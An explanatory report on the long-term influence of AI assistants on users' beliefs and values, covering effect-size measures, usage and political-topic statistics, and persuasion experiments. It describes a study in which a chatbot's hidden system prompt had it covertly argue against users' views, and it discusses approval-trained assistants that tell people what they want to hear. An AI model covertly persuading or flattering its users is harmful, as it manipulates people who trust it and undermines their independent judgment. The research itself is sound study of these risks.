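# How personal AI assistants influence their users' beliefs and values over time

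## What long-term influence means and how it is measured

A personal AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that one person uses repeatedly for many tasks, including finding information, getting advice and writing. It often has a memory of earlier conversations. Someone who starts young may use such assistants for decades, but most experiments on chatbots and opinion cover one conversation on one subject. The influence of years of use is harder to study. It can be compared with the influence of compulsory schooling and the mass media, which have long supplied whole populations with facts and opinions.

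An assistant's long-term influence is the part of the change in a user's beliefs and values that would not have happened without it. For example, a thirty-year-old office worker might ask one assistant how to word a complaint to her manager, whether a blood pressure reading is high, at what age her son should have a phone, and what the dispute over a new housing law is about. At five questions a day, she will ask more than 18,000 in ten years. Her opinions would change over that time even without the assistant, because she will grow older, move house and talk to other people. Researchers cannot observe how she would have changed without it, so they randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, or to none, and compare the group averages.

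### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A factual belief is an estimate of how likely something is to be true. *Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005) treats it as something a person can express as a probability between 0 and 1, or as a degree of certainty, and uses "attitude" for a response on a scale from unfavourable to favourable. The woman might believe with 80 percent confidence that the housing law will lower rents; her support for the law is an attitude. A value is a general goal, such as security or achievement, that guides choices across many situations. If security matters a great deal to her, it will influence her view of the housing law, her choice of job, her savings and the rules she sets for her son.

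Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) point out in *Attitudes and Values* that attitudes can be positive or negative, whereas values are mostly things people regard as good. People in most countries also rank values in a similar order, with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom. Schwartz (2022) adds that almost any decision involves several values, and that their relative importance guides the choice. A change in values is therefore usually a change in value priority, meaning the weight a person gives one value relative to others when making a judgment. For example, someone whose priorities changed would still care about both security and freedom, but would settle conflicts between them differently.

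A formula from the psychologist Martin Fishbein, which Wyer and Albarracin discuss, shows how beliefs feed into attitudes:

A = Σ bᵢeᵢ

Here A is the attitude to an object, bᵢ is the strength of the belief that the object has attribute i, and eᵢ is how good or bad the person finds that attribute. Suppose the woman is 80 percent sure that the law will lower rents, which she rates +3, and 50 percent sure that it will cost the town a park, which she rates −2. Her attitude is 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.4. If her assistant's answers raise her confidence about the park to 90 percent, her attitude falls to 0.6, although nobody has argued against the law and she cares about rents and parks as much as before. If she instead came to care twice as much about green space, her attitude would fall to 0.4, and her views on roads, farming and where to live would probably shift too. Hanel and colleagues report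 an experiment that gives some support to this spillover, in which an attack on the value of equality changed attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Wyer and Albarracin observe that "Cigarette smoking is unhealthy" and "Cigarette smoking is detestable" have the same structure, so someone might agree with either because it seems true. They also suggest that people may work out many of their beliefs only when asked, from whatever comes to mind. If so, someone whose survey answer differs from last year's may have remembered different facts without consciously changing their mind. This makes influence harder to measure, but the influence can still be real, because an assistant that supplies many of a person's facts also affects what comes to mind.

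### Barnes's argument about interaction time

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave an early and detailed argument for taking assistants seriously as an influence, and credited many of the ideas to Carl Shulman. She first argues that people are hard to persuade. They evolved among others who stood to gain from manipulating them, so a short exchange with a party they don't trust would probably not change their important actions. She sees similar evidence in politics. Canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects, if any, and about 5 percent of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. In one review, she found cases where propaganda or misinformation shifted vote shares by 1 to 2 percentage points, although people's exposure was also small, sometimes a few minutes of television a week.

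According to Barnes, existing persuasion, such as campaigning, is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". A canvasser gets a few minutes with a person, while a friend or partner gets years. Barnes thinks friends and partners likely have a much larger effect on a person's views, though she concedes that data are hard to come by. An assistant can hold a personal conversation with every user at any hour, so its influence could be large even if it argued no better than a person.

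Her "assistant bot" case is the closest to the woman and her chatbot. Developers tailor an assistant to one user, who can use it as much as they like. It gives correct and relevant answers about daily life, where the user can check them, and generally sounds knowledgeable and wise. There is then a probability of about one half that the user turns to it for advice on matters they can't check, expects it to be more reliable than their friends, lets it filter their information (by reading its summaries of the news, for example) and becomes locked in to the product. The important step is extending trust from matters the user can check to matters they can't. An assistant that has been right about the boiler and the tax form deserves some trust, but a good record on boilers is weak evidence that it will be right about a contested housing law.

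Barnes's best-known comparison, with "a partner who's fairly charismatic and opinionated", is about a different product, the "companion bot", with which a user forms an emotional bond over some months. She extends the comparison to AI persuasion in general when discussing reasons for doubt, but she had no measurements to support it. Partners are also an awkward benchmark because couples partly choose each other for their opinions, so some of their agreement predates any influence.

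Her 30 percent estimate is the chance that an assistant bot would be technically possible, with about $100 million of effort beyond general progress in machine learning, at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. She also gave the companion bot 30 percent. She gave 15 percent to "highly competent persuasion", in which people who know that an AI may be lying still have an even chance of coming to trust it above other sources. She called all three "very made-up numbers". They are estimates about the order in which technologies arrive, so the 30 percent is not the chance that assistants will change what people believe. Chatbots that remember their users and personalise their answers are now ordinary products, but finding out whether users defer to them as she described requires evidence about behaviour, which her post could not provide.

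The argument also doesn't require anyone to intend the influence. Barnes expected that developers who train assistants on customers' approval would tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. A study that measured only whether people changed their minds would miss much of that effect.

The post discusses schools only in its scenarios of possible futures. In her pessimistic one, AI tutors become the main method of teaching because children do better on tests with them, and authoritarian states tune the tutors to instil an ideology, using multi-year studies of which tactics work. Parents might also use customised tutors to pass on their own views more effectively than they could by choosing a school. In her central scenario, tutors in authoritarian states are not significantly better at indoctrination than the existing teachers and curriculum,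 apart from a small gain from one-to-one teaching and the removal of dissenting staff. The result is similar in her optimistic scenario, because data on long-term opinion change are hard to get and no one has a strong incentive to achieve it over years. She doesn't estimate how far schools shape beliefs in the first place, so it is unclear how strong an influence a tutor would have if it were no better than a school at indoctrination.

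### Reading an effect size

Studies of persuasion report their results in several units, and the same result can look large in one and negligible in another. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports most of its findings in more than one unit. The researchers had registered voters in three American states use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group was exposed to covert persuasion. Their chatbot's system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see) told it to argue in passing against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation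 openly devoted to arguing against their view (overt persuasion).

| Estimate | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Percentage points on a yes/no item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Covert, those it actually reached | 0.068 | 0.094 | – |
| Overt, one conversation | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 |

A standard deviation (SD) measures how much people's answers normally vary, and an SD effect expresses a change relative to that spread. Researchers can therefore compare a study that used a five-point scale with one that used a hundred-point scale. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 SD moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 64th percentile, and an effect of 0.034 SD moves them to about the 51st. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, warn against calling effects small,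 medium or large without a frame of reference, and recommend comparing them with familiar benchmarks. They give their benchmarks as correlations. Converted to SDs for two groups of equal size, the relief that antihistamines bring to a runny nose is roughly 0.2 SD, and the average height difference between men and women is about 1.8 SD.

Percentage points are easier to picture but depend on where the researcher draws the line. Velez and colleagues counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour, and neutral or opposed answers as votes against. A modest shift in attitude changes the percentage much more when many people are close to the line than when few are. Splitting a scale in two also discards information. The covert effect of 1 point has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the data on this item are compatible with no effect.

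The two covert rows of the table differ because many participants in the covert group never had a conversation that let the chatbot make its intended argument. The intention-to-treat effect, 0.034 SD, is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. Assignment raised the share who heard the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.068 SD, allowing for rounding, as the effect on people who heard the argument because of their assignment. This assumes that the hidden instruction changed attitudes only through those conversations. Simply comparing people who heard the argument with people who did not would be misleading, since people who often talk about money and work may already differ in their politics. The intention-to-treat effect is the relevant figure for a company that alters an assistant for all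 its users, while the effect on those reached better measures how strongly the argument influences people who hear it.

### The persuasion rate

Research on voting and the news media often uses another measure, which allows both for how many people received a message and for how many remained to be convinced. The persuasion rate is the percentage of people who change their answer or behaviour among those who received a message and were not already persuaded. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, write it as:

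f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

In the formula, yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that hold the view or take the action, and eT and eC are the shares of each group that received the message. The term y0 is the share that would do so without any message. When researchers cannot observe y0, they usually substitute yC, which is safe if few people in the control group received the message or if its effect was small.

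Suppose a provider changes an assistant so that it favours a congestion charge whenever city traffic comes up. Afterwards, 43 percent of its users support the charge, compared with 40 percent of a control group using the ordinary version. Traffic came up for 25 percent of the altered version's users, who therefore received the message. Nobody in the control group received it, so y0 is also 40 percent. Dividing the difference of 0.03 by 0.25 gives 0.12, and dividing that by 0.60, the share who were not already supporters, gives a persuasion rate of 0.20, or 20 percent.

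This adjustment can reconcile findings that look very different. DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare three studies of partisan news. The raw effects on vote share were 0.4, 2.2 and 11.2 percentage points, but the persuasion rates were all between about 10 and 20 percent.

The formula gives the true persuasion rate for everybody only if those who received the message are as persuadable as those who did not. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that in general it does not give the persuasion rate of any actual population, and that using yC in place of y0 can produce a result above 100 percent. They instead calculate upper and lower limits on the rate, assuming that the message moves nobody in the opposite direction. For the congestion charge, the group totals and exposure shares alone would put the rate for all users between 5 and 100 percent, because three quarters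 of them never heard the argument and nobody knows how they would have responded.

The rate also has no unit of time, so the "message" may be one postcard or several years of access to a television channel. It doesn't count people who already agreed and now agree more strongly, though Barnes expected assistants that train on approval to have this effect.

### Five quantities

The effect of ten years of answers on the woman in the example depends on five quantities. Exposure is how often her conversations touch on a given belief or value. The effect per contact is how far one such conversation moves her, and retention is the share of that movement that remains after a given time. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the overt conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD in a survey taken immediately afterwards. That result alone doesn't show how much of the effect would remain months later.

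The effects of repeated contacts can accumulate. Funder and Ozer borrow an example from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who found that a baseball player's skill has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the result of a single turn at bat. Over about 550 turns in a season, that is enough to separate good teams from bad ones. Unlike hits, which stay on the scoreboard, changes in opinion may fade. Funder and Ozer also acknowledge that people can get used to a repeated stimulus and stop responding. Anvari and colleagues (2022), in *Not all effects are indispensable*, object that several mechanisms are likely to act on an effect at once, so nobody should assume that the effect will grow. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) challenges the baseball analogy more strongly, arguing that small departures from Abelson's assumptions can make a long-term effect smaller than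 the one measured on a single occasion, even if people do not get used to the stimulus. A small effect per contact therefore does not show whether the total effect will be small or large.

Uniformity is how far the influence pushes different people in the same direction. It matters much more for what happens to the woman's country than for what happens to her. Her husband's opinions reach one person, and other people's husbands hold different opinions, so much of that influence cancels out across a population. The influence of an assistant with the same slant for millions of users doesn't cancel out in this way, and a shift of 1 percentage point, which no single user would notice, could decide a close election. The covert chatbot in the 2026 experiment argued against whatever each person already thought, pushing supporters of a basic income towards opposing it and opponents towards supporting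 it. On a national scale, that could leave average support almost unchanged while reducing the variety of opinion, an outcome known as homogenisation.

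## How much people use AI assistants and how often politics or values come up

A user's exposure depends on how much they use an assistant and what they talk to it about. About half of American adults don't use chatbots at all. Those who do mostly ask for help with practical tasks. Politics is a small part of their conversations, though its share rises sharply around elections.

### How many people use assistants, and for how long

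The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of them used chatbots and 24 percent did so daily, including 12 percent of all adults who used them several times a day and 4 percent who used them almost constantly. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 34 percent of people aged 30 to 49 used chatbots daily, compared with 7 percent of those aged 65 or older.

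Total use rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, although Pew changed its question in between. Growth may slow, because about seven in ten non-users told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5 percent said they were highly likely to.

Another series of polls found lower use but faster growth. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (2026), reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August. The March figure should be higher than the 24 percent Pew found for daily use a month earlier, because it also includes people who use AI six days a week, but it is only a third as high. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain much of the gap, and the upward trend is easier to trust than either poll's estimate of the level.

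Pew also found that about four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, and 38 percent of employed adults used them for tasks at work. Only 13 percent of adults got news from them, and 10 percent used them for emotional support or advice. These figures count anyone who ever uses a chatbot for that purpose, so someone who asked about a headline once counts the same as someone who asks every morning. ChatGPT was the most common choice, used by 44 percent of adults, compared with 24 percent for Gemini. This concentration could make chatbots' influence on users more uniform.

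Some people who don't use chatbots still read text written by similar systems. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Only 49 percent used chatbots, so at least 11 percent of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. Records of chatbot conversations don't include this exposure.

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, as have more than a third of nine-year-olds. These figures come from Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which surveyed 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Having used a chatbot once doesn't mean a child relies on it, but a child who becomes a regular user at nine could keep using chatbots for another sixty or seventy years.

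*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) cites OpenAI's count of roughly 700 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in July 2025, who sent 18 billion messages a week. That is about 26 messages per user per week, or nearly four a day. The office worker who asks five questions a day is a fairly ordinary user by this measure, although heavy users pull the average up and the typical person probably sends fewer. More than 70 percent of this consumer use was unrelated to work. The totals are more than a year old, and Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks apps, projected in June that the time people spend on generative AI apps worldwide would more than double in a year.

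Good data on minutes per day are scarcer. The clearest 2026 figure is for teenagers, who average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story. Fewer than 2 percent of teenagers use it for more than three hours at a stretch. These numbers exclude time on other companies' chatbots, and OpenAI released them while technology companies were under pressure over harm to children. The average also doesn't show how much use varies, from checking one homework answer to talking to the chatbot all evening. For an adult who uses an assistant regularly, 20 minutes a day seems a reasonable working assumption, though it is not a measured figure.

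### How often politics comes up

Zu examined 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 percent of them. A conversation counted as political if at least one of the user's messages was. The definition was broad, covering elections, parties, policy, courts, taxes, immigration, war and dealings with public offices, so a request for help with a benefits form was included.

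Most of these requests were practical. Of the political messages, 64.7 percent asked for information or an explanation, 13.0 percent asked for help with writing and 11.8 percent asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Users stated or argued for an opinion in 9.4 percent of the messages. In the largest collection, only 4.8 percent of the political conversations were about elections and voting, while policy and government services each accounted for almost 19 percent.

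Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that conversations touching on politics, public policy or social issues made up about 5.75 percent of American use of Claude.ai, and those about elections or voting about 0.51 percent. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 percent. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), the sample was 250,000 conversations from 21 to 27 September, and 0.01 percent was the upper end of the range that Anthropic considered statistically plausible.

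The share of conversations that count as political depends heavily on how researchers define them. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used Anthropic data from April and May, in which each conversation had one main topic, and put "politics and public record" at about half a percent. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's September figure for conversations that touch on politics at all. The narrower label probably explains most of the difference, because a conversation that moves from rent to rent control would count as touching on politics but not as having politics as its main topic. The election season may also explain part of the difference.

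| Conversations | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three public collections, 2023–2025 (Zu) | Any message about politics or government, broadly defined | 3.9% |
| US Claude, April–May 2026 (Free Systems) | Politics and public record as the main topic | about 0.5% |
| US Claude, September 2026 (Anthropic) | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| US Claude, September 2026 (Anthropic) | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
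| US Claude, Election Day 2026 (Anthropic) | Touches on politics | about 10% |
| US Claude, Election Day 2026 (Anthropic) | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

The last two rows, from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), show that political exposure comes in bursts. Elections or voting came up about ten times as often on Election Day as in late September. Free Systems found a smaller rise earlier in the year. In eight states with May primaries, the political share of Claude conversations rose about 20 percent relative to 22 states with later primaries. Conversations on related subjects, such as geopolitics and personal finance, did not rise in the same way, which makes it more likely that the primaries caused the increase.

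If each of the office worker's five daily questions were a separate conversation, and if she were typical of American Claude users in September 2026, about 105 of her questions in a year would touch on politics in the broad sense and about nine would concern elections. She would ask how to vote once every five or six years. Those 105 questions would cover many subjects, from parking rules to wars, so the housing law might come up only a few times. Similarly, the covert chatbot often had no opportunity to argue about basic income.

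### What the conversation records can't show

None of these collections is a random sample of what people ask assistants. Zu's largest source, WildChat, supplies about three quarters of the conversations. It comes from free public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to the release of what they typed, so people with something private to ask had good reason to use another service. The second source, LMSYS-Chat, comes from a website where visitors tried out and compared models in the spring and summer of 2023, when many were presumably testing the technology. The third, ShareChat, consists of conversations that users chose to make public through a link.

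Politics comes up much more often in conversations that users chose to share. It appeared in 18.7 percent of the ShareChat conversations, compared with 3.3 percent in WildChat and 3.9 percent in LMSYS-Chat. People share what they find interesting or want others to see, so they are more likely to share a political argument than a corrected spreadsheet. Zu therefore warns against treating any of these rates as an estimate for all users.

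The labelling also has errors, which lean towards counting too many messages as political. Zu had a language model sort the messages and compared its labels with human judgments on 3,000 of them. The model caught 92 percent of the messages that people considered political, but people disagreed with 23 percent of the ones it marked as political.

Rates also differ by region. In WildChat, politics came up in 5.8 percent of conversations from sub-Saharan Africa and 2.3 percent of those from North America. One possible reason is that people use chatbots for political information where other sources are scarce, censored or distrusted. Another is that where few people use chatbots, those who do are more educated or more interested in politics than the people around them. Zu's data can't be used to separate the two explanations. If the first is right, assistants have more room to change people's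 beliefs in these places, because users have little to compare the answers with.

A company's own records don't rely on volunteers, and they are much more recent. But only 6 percent of American adults told Pew that they used Claude, and they may well differ from ChatGPT's users in their work and politics. Anthropic also decides which categories to count and which results to publish, and it has an interest in showing that people rarely ask its product how to vote. In a post about giving outside researchers access to its data, Anthropic concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions, and adds that the public collections skew towards casual use.

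These figures are shares of conversations, not people. If half a percent of conversations concern elections, every user might raise the subject once in 200 conversations, or a few enthusiasts might raise it every day and the rest never. The first pattern would spread a little influence across all users, while the second would concentrate it on people who probably already have firm opinions. Researchers would have to follow the same users over time to tell which pattern is occurring.

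### Requests for advice

A conversation can involve values without any political content. When the office worker asks at what age her son should have a phone, the assistant has to weigh his safety against his independence, and perhaps against his standing with his friends. A classifier for political content wouldn't flag the conversation. It would also be hard to count as moral advice, since she didn't ask what was right, and it would probably appear under parenting in a usage report.

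The available figures therefore cover uses that only overlap with moral advice. Pew found that 20 percent of adults under 30 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 27 percent for medical advice. The share of messages looks much smaller. OpenAI's 2025 study of ordinary ChatGPT use, by Chatterji and colleagues, found that 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Both findings can be true because a person may ask about a divorce for one week and about recipes for the rest of the year.

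Broader categories give higher numbers. Zu cites a June 2026 Anthropic report that lists guidance as 11 percent of what users get from Claude, though that must include plenty of advice on subjects like software and exercise. In the same report, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends, when people turned from business letters and slides to emotional support, medical questions and investments. Using OpenAI's data, Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that advice grew from 5.5 to 9.0 percent of Americans' use of ChatGPT at work in a year.

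Between 2 and 11 percent of use might involve personal advice, and only part of that would touch on values. The office worker would ask roughly 35 to 200 personal-advice questions a year, at least several times the nine or so about elections.

Free Systems found that only 3 percent of political conversations with Claude ended in advice or a recommendation, a much smaller share than in other categories. But Anthropic found that users were far more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. These contests get little coverage, and a voter who has read nothing about two candidates for judge has few opinions to weigh against Claude's answer, so a few minutes of conversation could decide her vote.

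### Hours compared with school and the media

Someone who uses an AI assistant for 20 minutes a day spends about 122 hours a year with it, far less time than a child spends in school. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in *Education at a Glance* that compulsory lessons average roughly 800 hours a year in primary school and 900 in lower secondary school, or about 7,600 hours over both stages. At 20 minutes a day, it would take more than 60 years to spend that long with an assistant.

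Television also takes up more time than assistants. In recent years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' American Time Use Survey has found that people aged 15 and over watch a little over two and a half hours a day. A 2023 Gallup survey found that teenagers spent 4.8 hours a day on social media, including YouTube, and the Youth AI Safety Institute estimates that they spend about eight hours a day on all screen entertainment.

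| Activity | Time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, US teenagers | under 15 minutes a day | under 91 |
| Assistant, regular adult user (assumed) | 20 minutes a day | 122 |
| Compulsory lessons, primary school | – | about 800 |
| Compulsory lessons, lower secondary school | – | about 900 |
| Television, US, aged 15 and over | about 2.6 hours a day | about 950 |
| Social media, US teenagers | 4.8 hours a day | about 1,750 |
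| All screen entertainment, US teenagers | about 8 hours a day | about 2,900 |

These rows vary in reliability. The law sets school hours, OpenAI measured its own product, and the media figures depend on what people remember or report. The categories also overlap, since social media is a form of screen entertainment. But the differences are too large for these errors to reverse, and assistants currently take up a small part of the day.

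Time spent is still a poor measure of influence, because most of it, in all these settings, has little to do with anyone's opinions. Children spend much of the school day on arithmetic and grammar, and many television viewers are watching sport or drama. If 5.75 percent of the office worker's time with her assistant touched on politics, that would be seven hours a year. This may be too low, because political conversations tend to be longer. In WildChat, politics appeared in 2.6 percent of conversations with one user message but in 12.4 percent of those with eleven or more.

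A small political share can also matter. According to Free Systems, Facebook's executives used to point out that only about 6 percent of what users saw was political, but this did little to reassure people who worried about Facebook's effect on democracy. A feed and a chatbot are hard to compare, since Facebook chose what to show and chatbot users choose what to ask. But that choice could make each minute with a chatbot more influential, because someone who types a question wants the answer and may be about to act on it, whereas people often leave a television on while they cook.

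The effect also depends on what the time with the assistant replaces. If the office worker would otherwise have read much the same about the housing law in a newspaper, asking her assistant may make little difference to her views. If she would otherwise have asked her brother, who opposes the law, or never looked into it, the same two minutes could change her views more.

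## What a single persuasive conversation changes

Researchers can measure how far one conversation moves a person more easily than how often a subject comes up. Most experiments test overt persuasion. In the largest, about nine minutes of conversation moved people's agreement with a political statement by roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale. Models have also outperformed campaign advertisements and expert human persuaders in direct comparisons. But the researchers paid people to take part and chose the subject, so the results show what a conversation can do if someone sits through it, and many assistant users never would.

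### How the experiments work

The method became widely known through a study of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain why they believed it and rate how strongly. They gave the explanation and rating to a language model and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that 2,190 Americans took part and that the conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by 20 percent on average.

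The drop in conspiracy beliefs was unexpected, because many researchers thought that facts had little effect on them. In *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, the effect persisted in most of the eight versions of the experiment. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which tested 955 people, found that it also held when people thought they were talking to a human, so special trust in machines is unlikely to be the main explanation. Costello and other colleagues have since found that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

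Political experiments follow much the same steps. Suppose the office worker takes part in one about her housing law. She first rates her agreement with several statements about the law from 0 to 100, and the researchers average her answers. A computer then randomly assigns her to a model told to argue for the law or to one that chats about a neutral subject. After a few exchanges, she rates the same statements again. If average support rises from 50 to 61 in the first group and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the argument raised support by 10 points. Researchers need the control group because some people answer differently the second time they see a question, even if nobody has argued with them.

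*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, rising to 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the position. A 200-word argument from two of the same models moved people by 6 or 7 points, so talking to the model added about 3 more.

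Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, applied the design to elections. In the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish campaigns, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates over three to five exchanges. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that about six minutes of conversation moved Americans' preferences by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, around 10 points among people who favoured the other candidate. The American effect was probably smaller in part because voters already knew so much about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Earlier research on campaigns found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about.

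Some effects have been smaller, even on matters of policy. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with 3,681 Americans about either immigration or teachers' political views in the classroom, and found effects of about 2.5 to 4 points. A six-turn conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a single written message. This conflicts with the British result, although GPT-4 was an older model and the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. The researchers also checked whether people whose opinions had become more moderate were more willing to respect their political opponents, but found weaker and inconsistent effects.

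### Comparisons with campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign material in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video advertisement in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Others talked to a chatbot that argued for the same policy. The advertisement raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

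The chatbots also did better than an advertisement when arguing against a higher minimum wage, with an effect of 13.6 points compared to 5.9. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Chen and colleagues took the advertisement's figure from their own earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, the models argued against whatever each participant already thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. These points are not the same unit as the 9.4 points in the British experiments. Chen and colleagues counted how many people ended up on each side of a cutoff, while the British researchers measured how far the average answer moved along a scale. Counting people also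 gave the more striking figure for the overt conversation run by Velez and colleagues.

The comparison with advertising also depends on the subject and the time involved. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which advertisements for candidates changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. That is far below the 13.5 points for the tuition video, so a chatbot can be more persuasive than the typical candidate advertisement without being especially persuasive. Participants in the tuition experiment typically read about 600 words from the chatbot, which takes longer than watching a one-minute video. The results therefore show that a conversation persuades more than an advertisement, but not that it persuades more per minute. Advertisers can also reach people who would never agree to the conversation.

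### Comparisons with skilled people

Conversations with people are a closer comparison. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had humans and models argue for the same ten British policies over the same text interface, without telling the people being persuaded whether their partner was a human or a model. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions and had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

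| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policies, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them returned to practise against the AI, study which of their own conversations had worked and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50 percent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

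Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. Some people would have switched sides without hearing any argument, so these figures overstate how many were persuaded.

All the persuaders in the experiment were strangers to their audience. An assistant most needs comparing with people the user knows and trusts, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not extend to them. Barnes's comparison was with friends and partners, who have had years to earn that trust. The conversations were also in writing, and the rules stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A doorstep canvasser doesn't have these restrictions and can see the listener's face.

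### From opinions to actions

People who change their answer in a survey do not always change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether 14,779 British adults would sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to another website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Conversations with AI averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

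The versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 in the second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies. With so few conditions, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. However, they also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. If the office worker already favours the housing law, a conversation could lead her to sign a petition for it without changing her opinion.

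In a similar test from the experiments with human persuaders, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence. Signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted email, and participants here could give at most £1, so neither result is strong evidence about whether a conversation could change how someone votes or whether they get vaccinated.

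### Factual claims, prompts and training

Much of the AI's advantage over people seems to come from how much it can say. In the experiments with debaters, the AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

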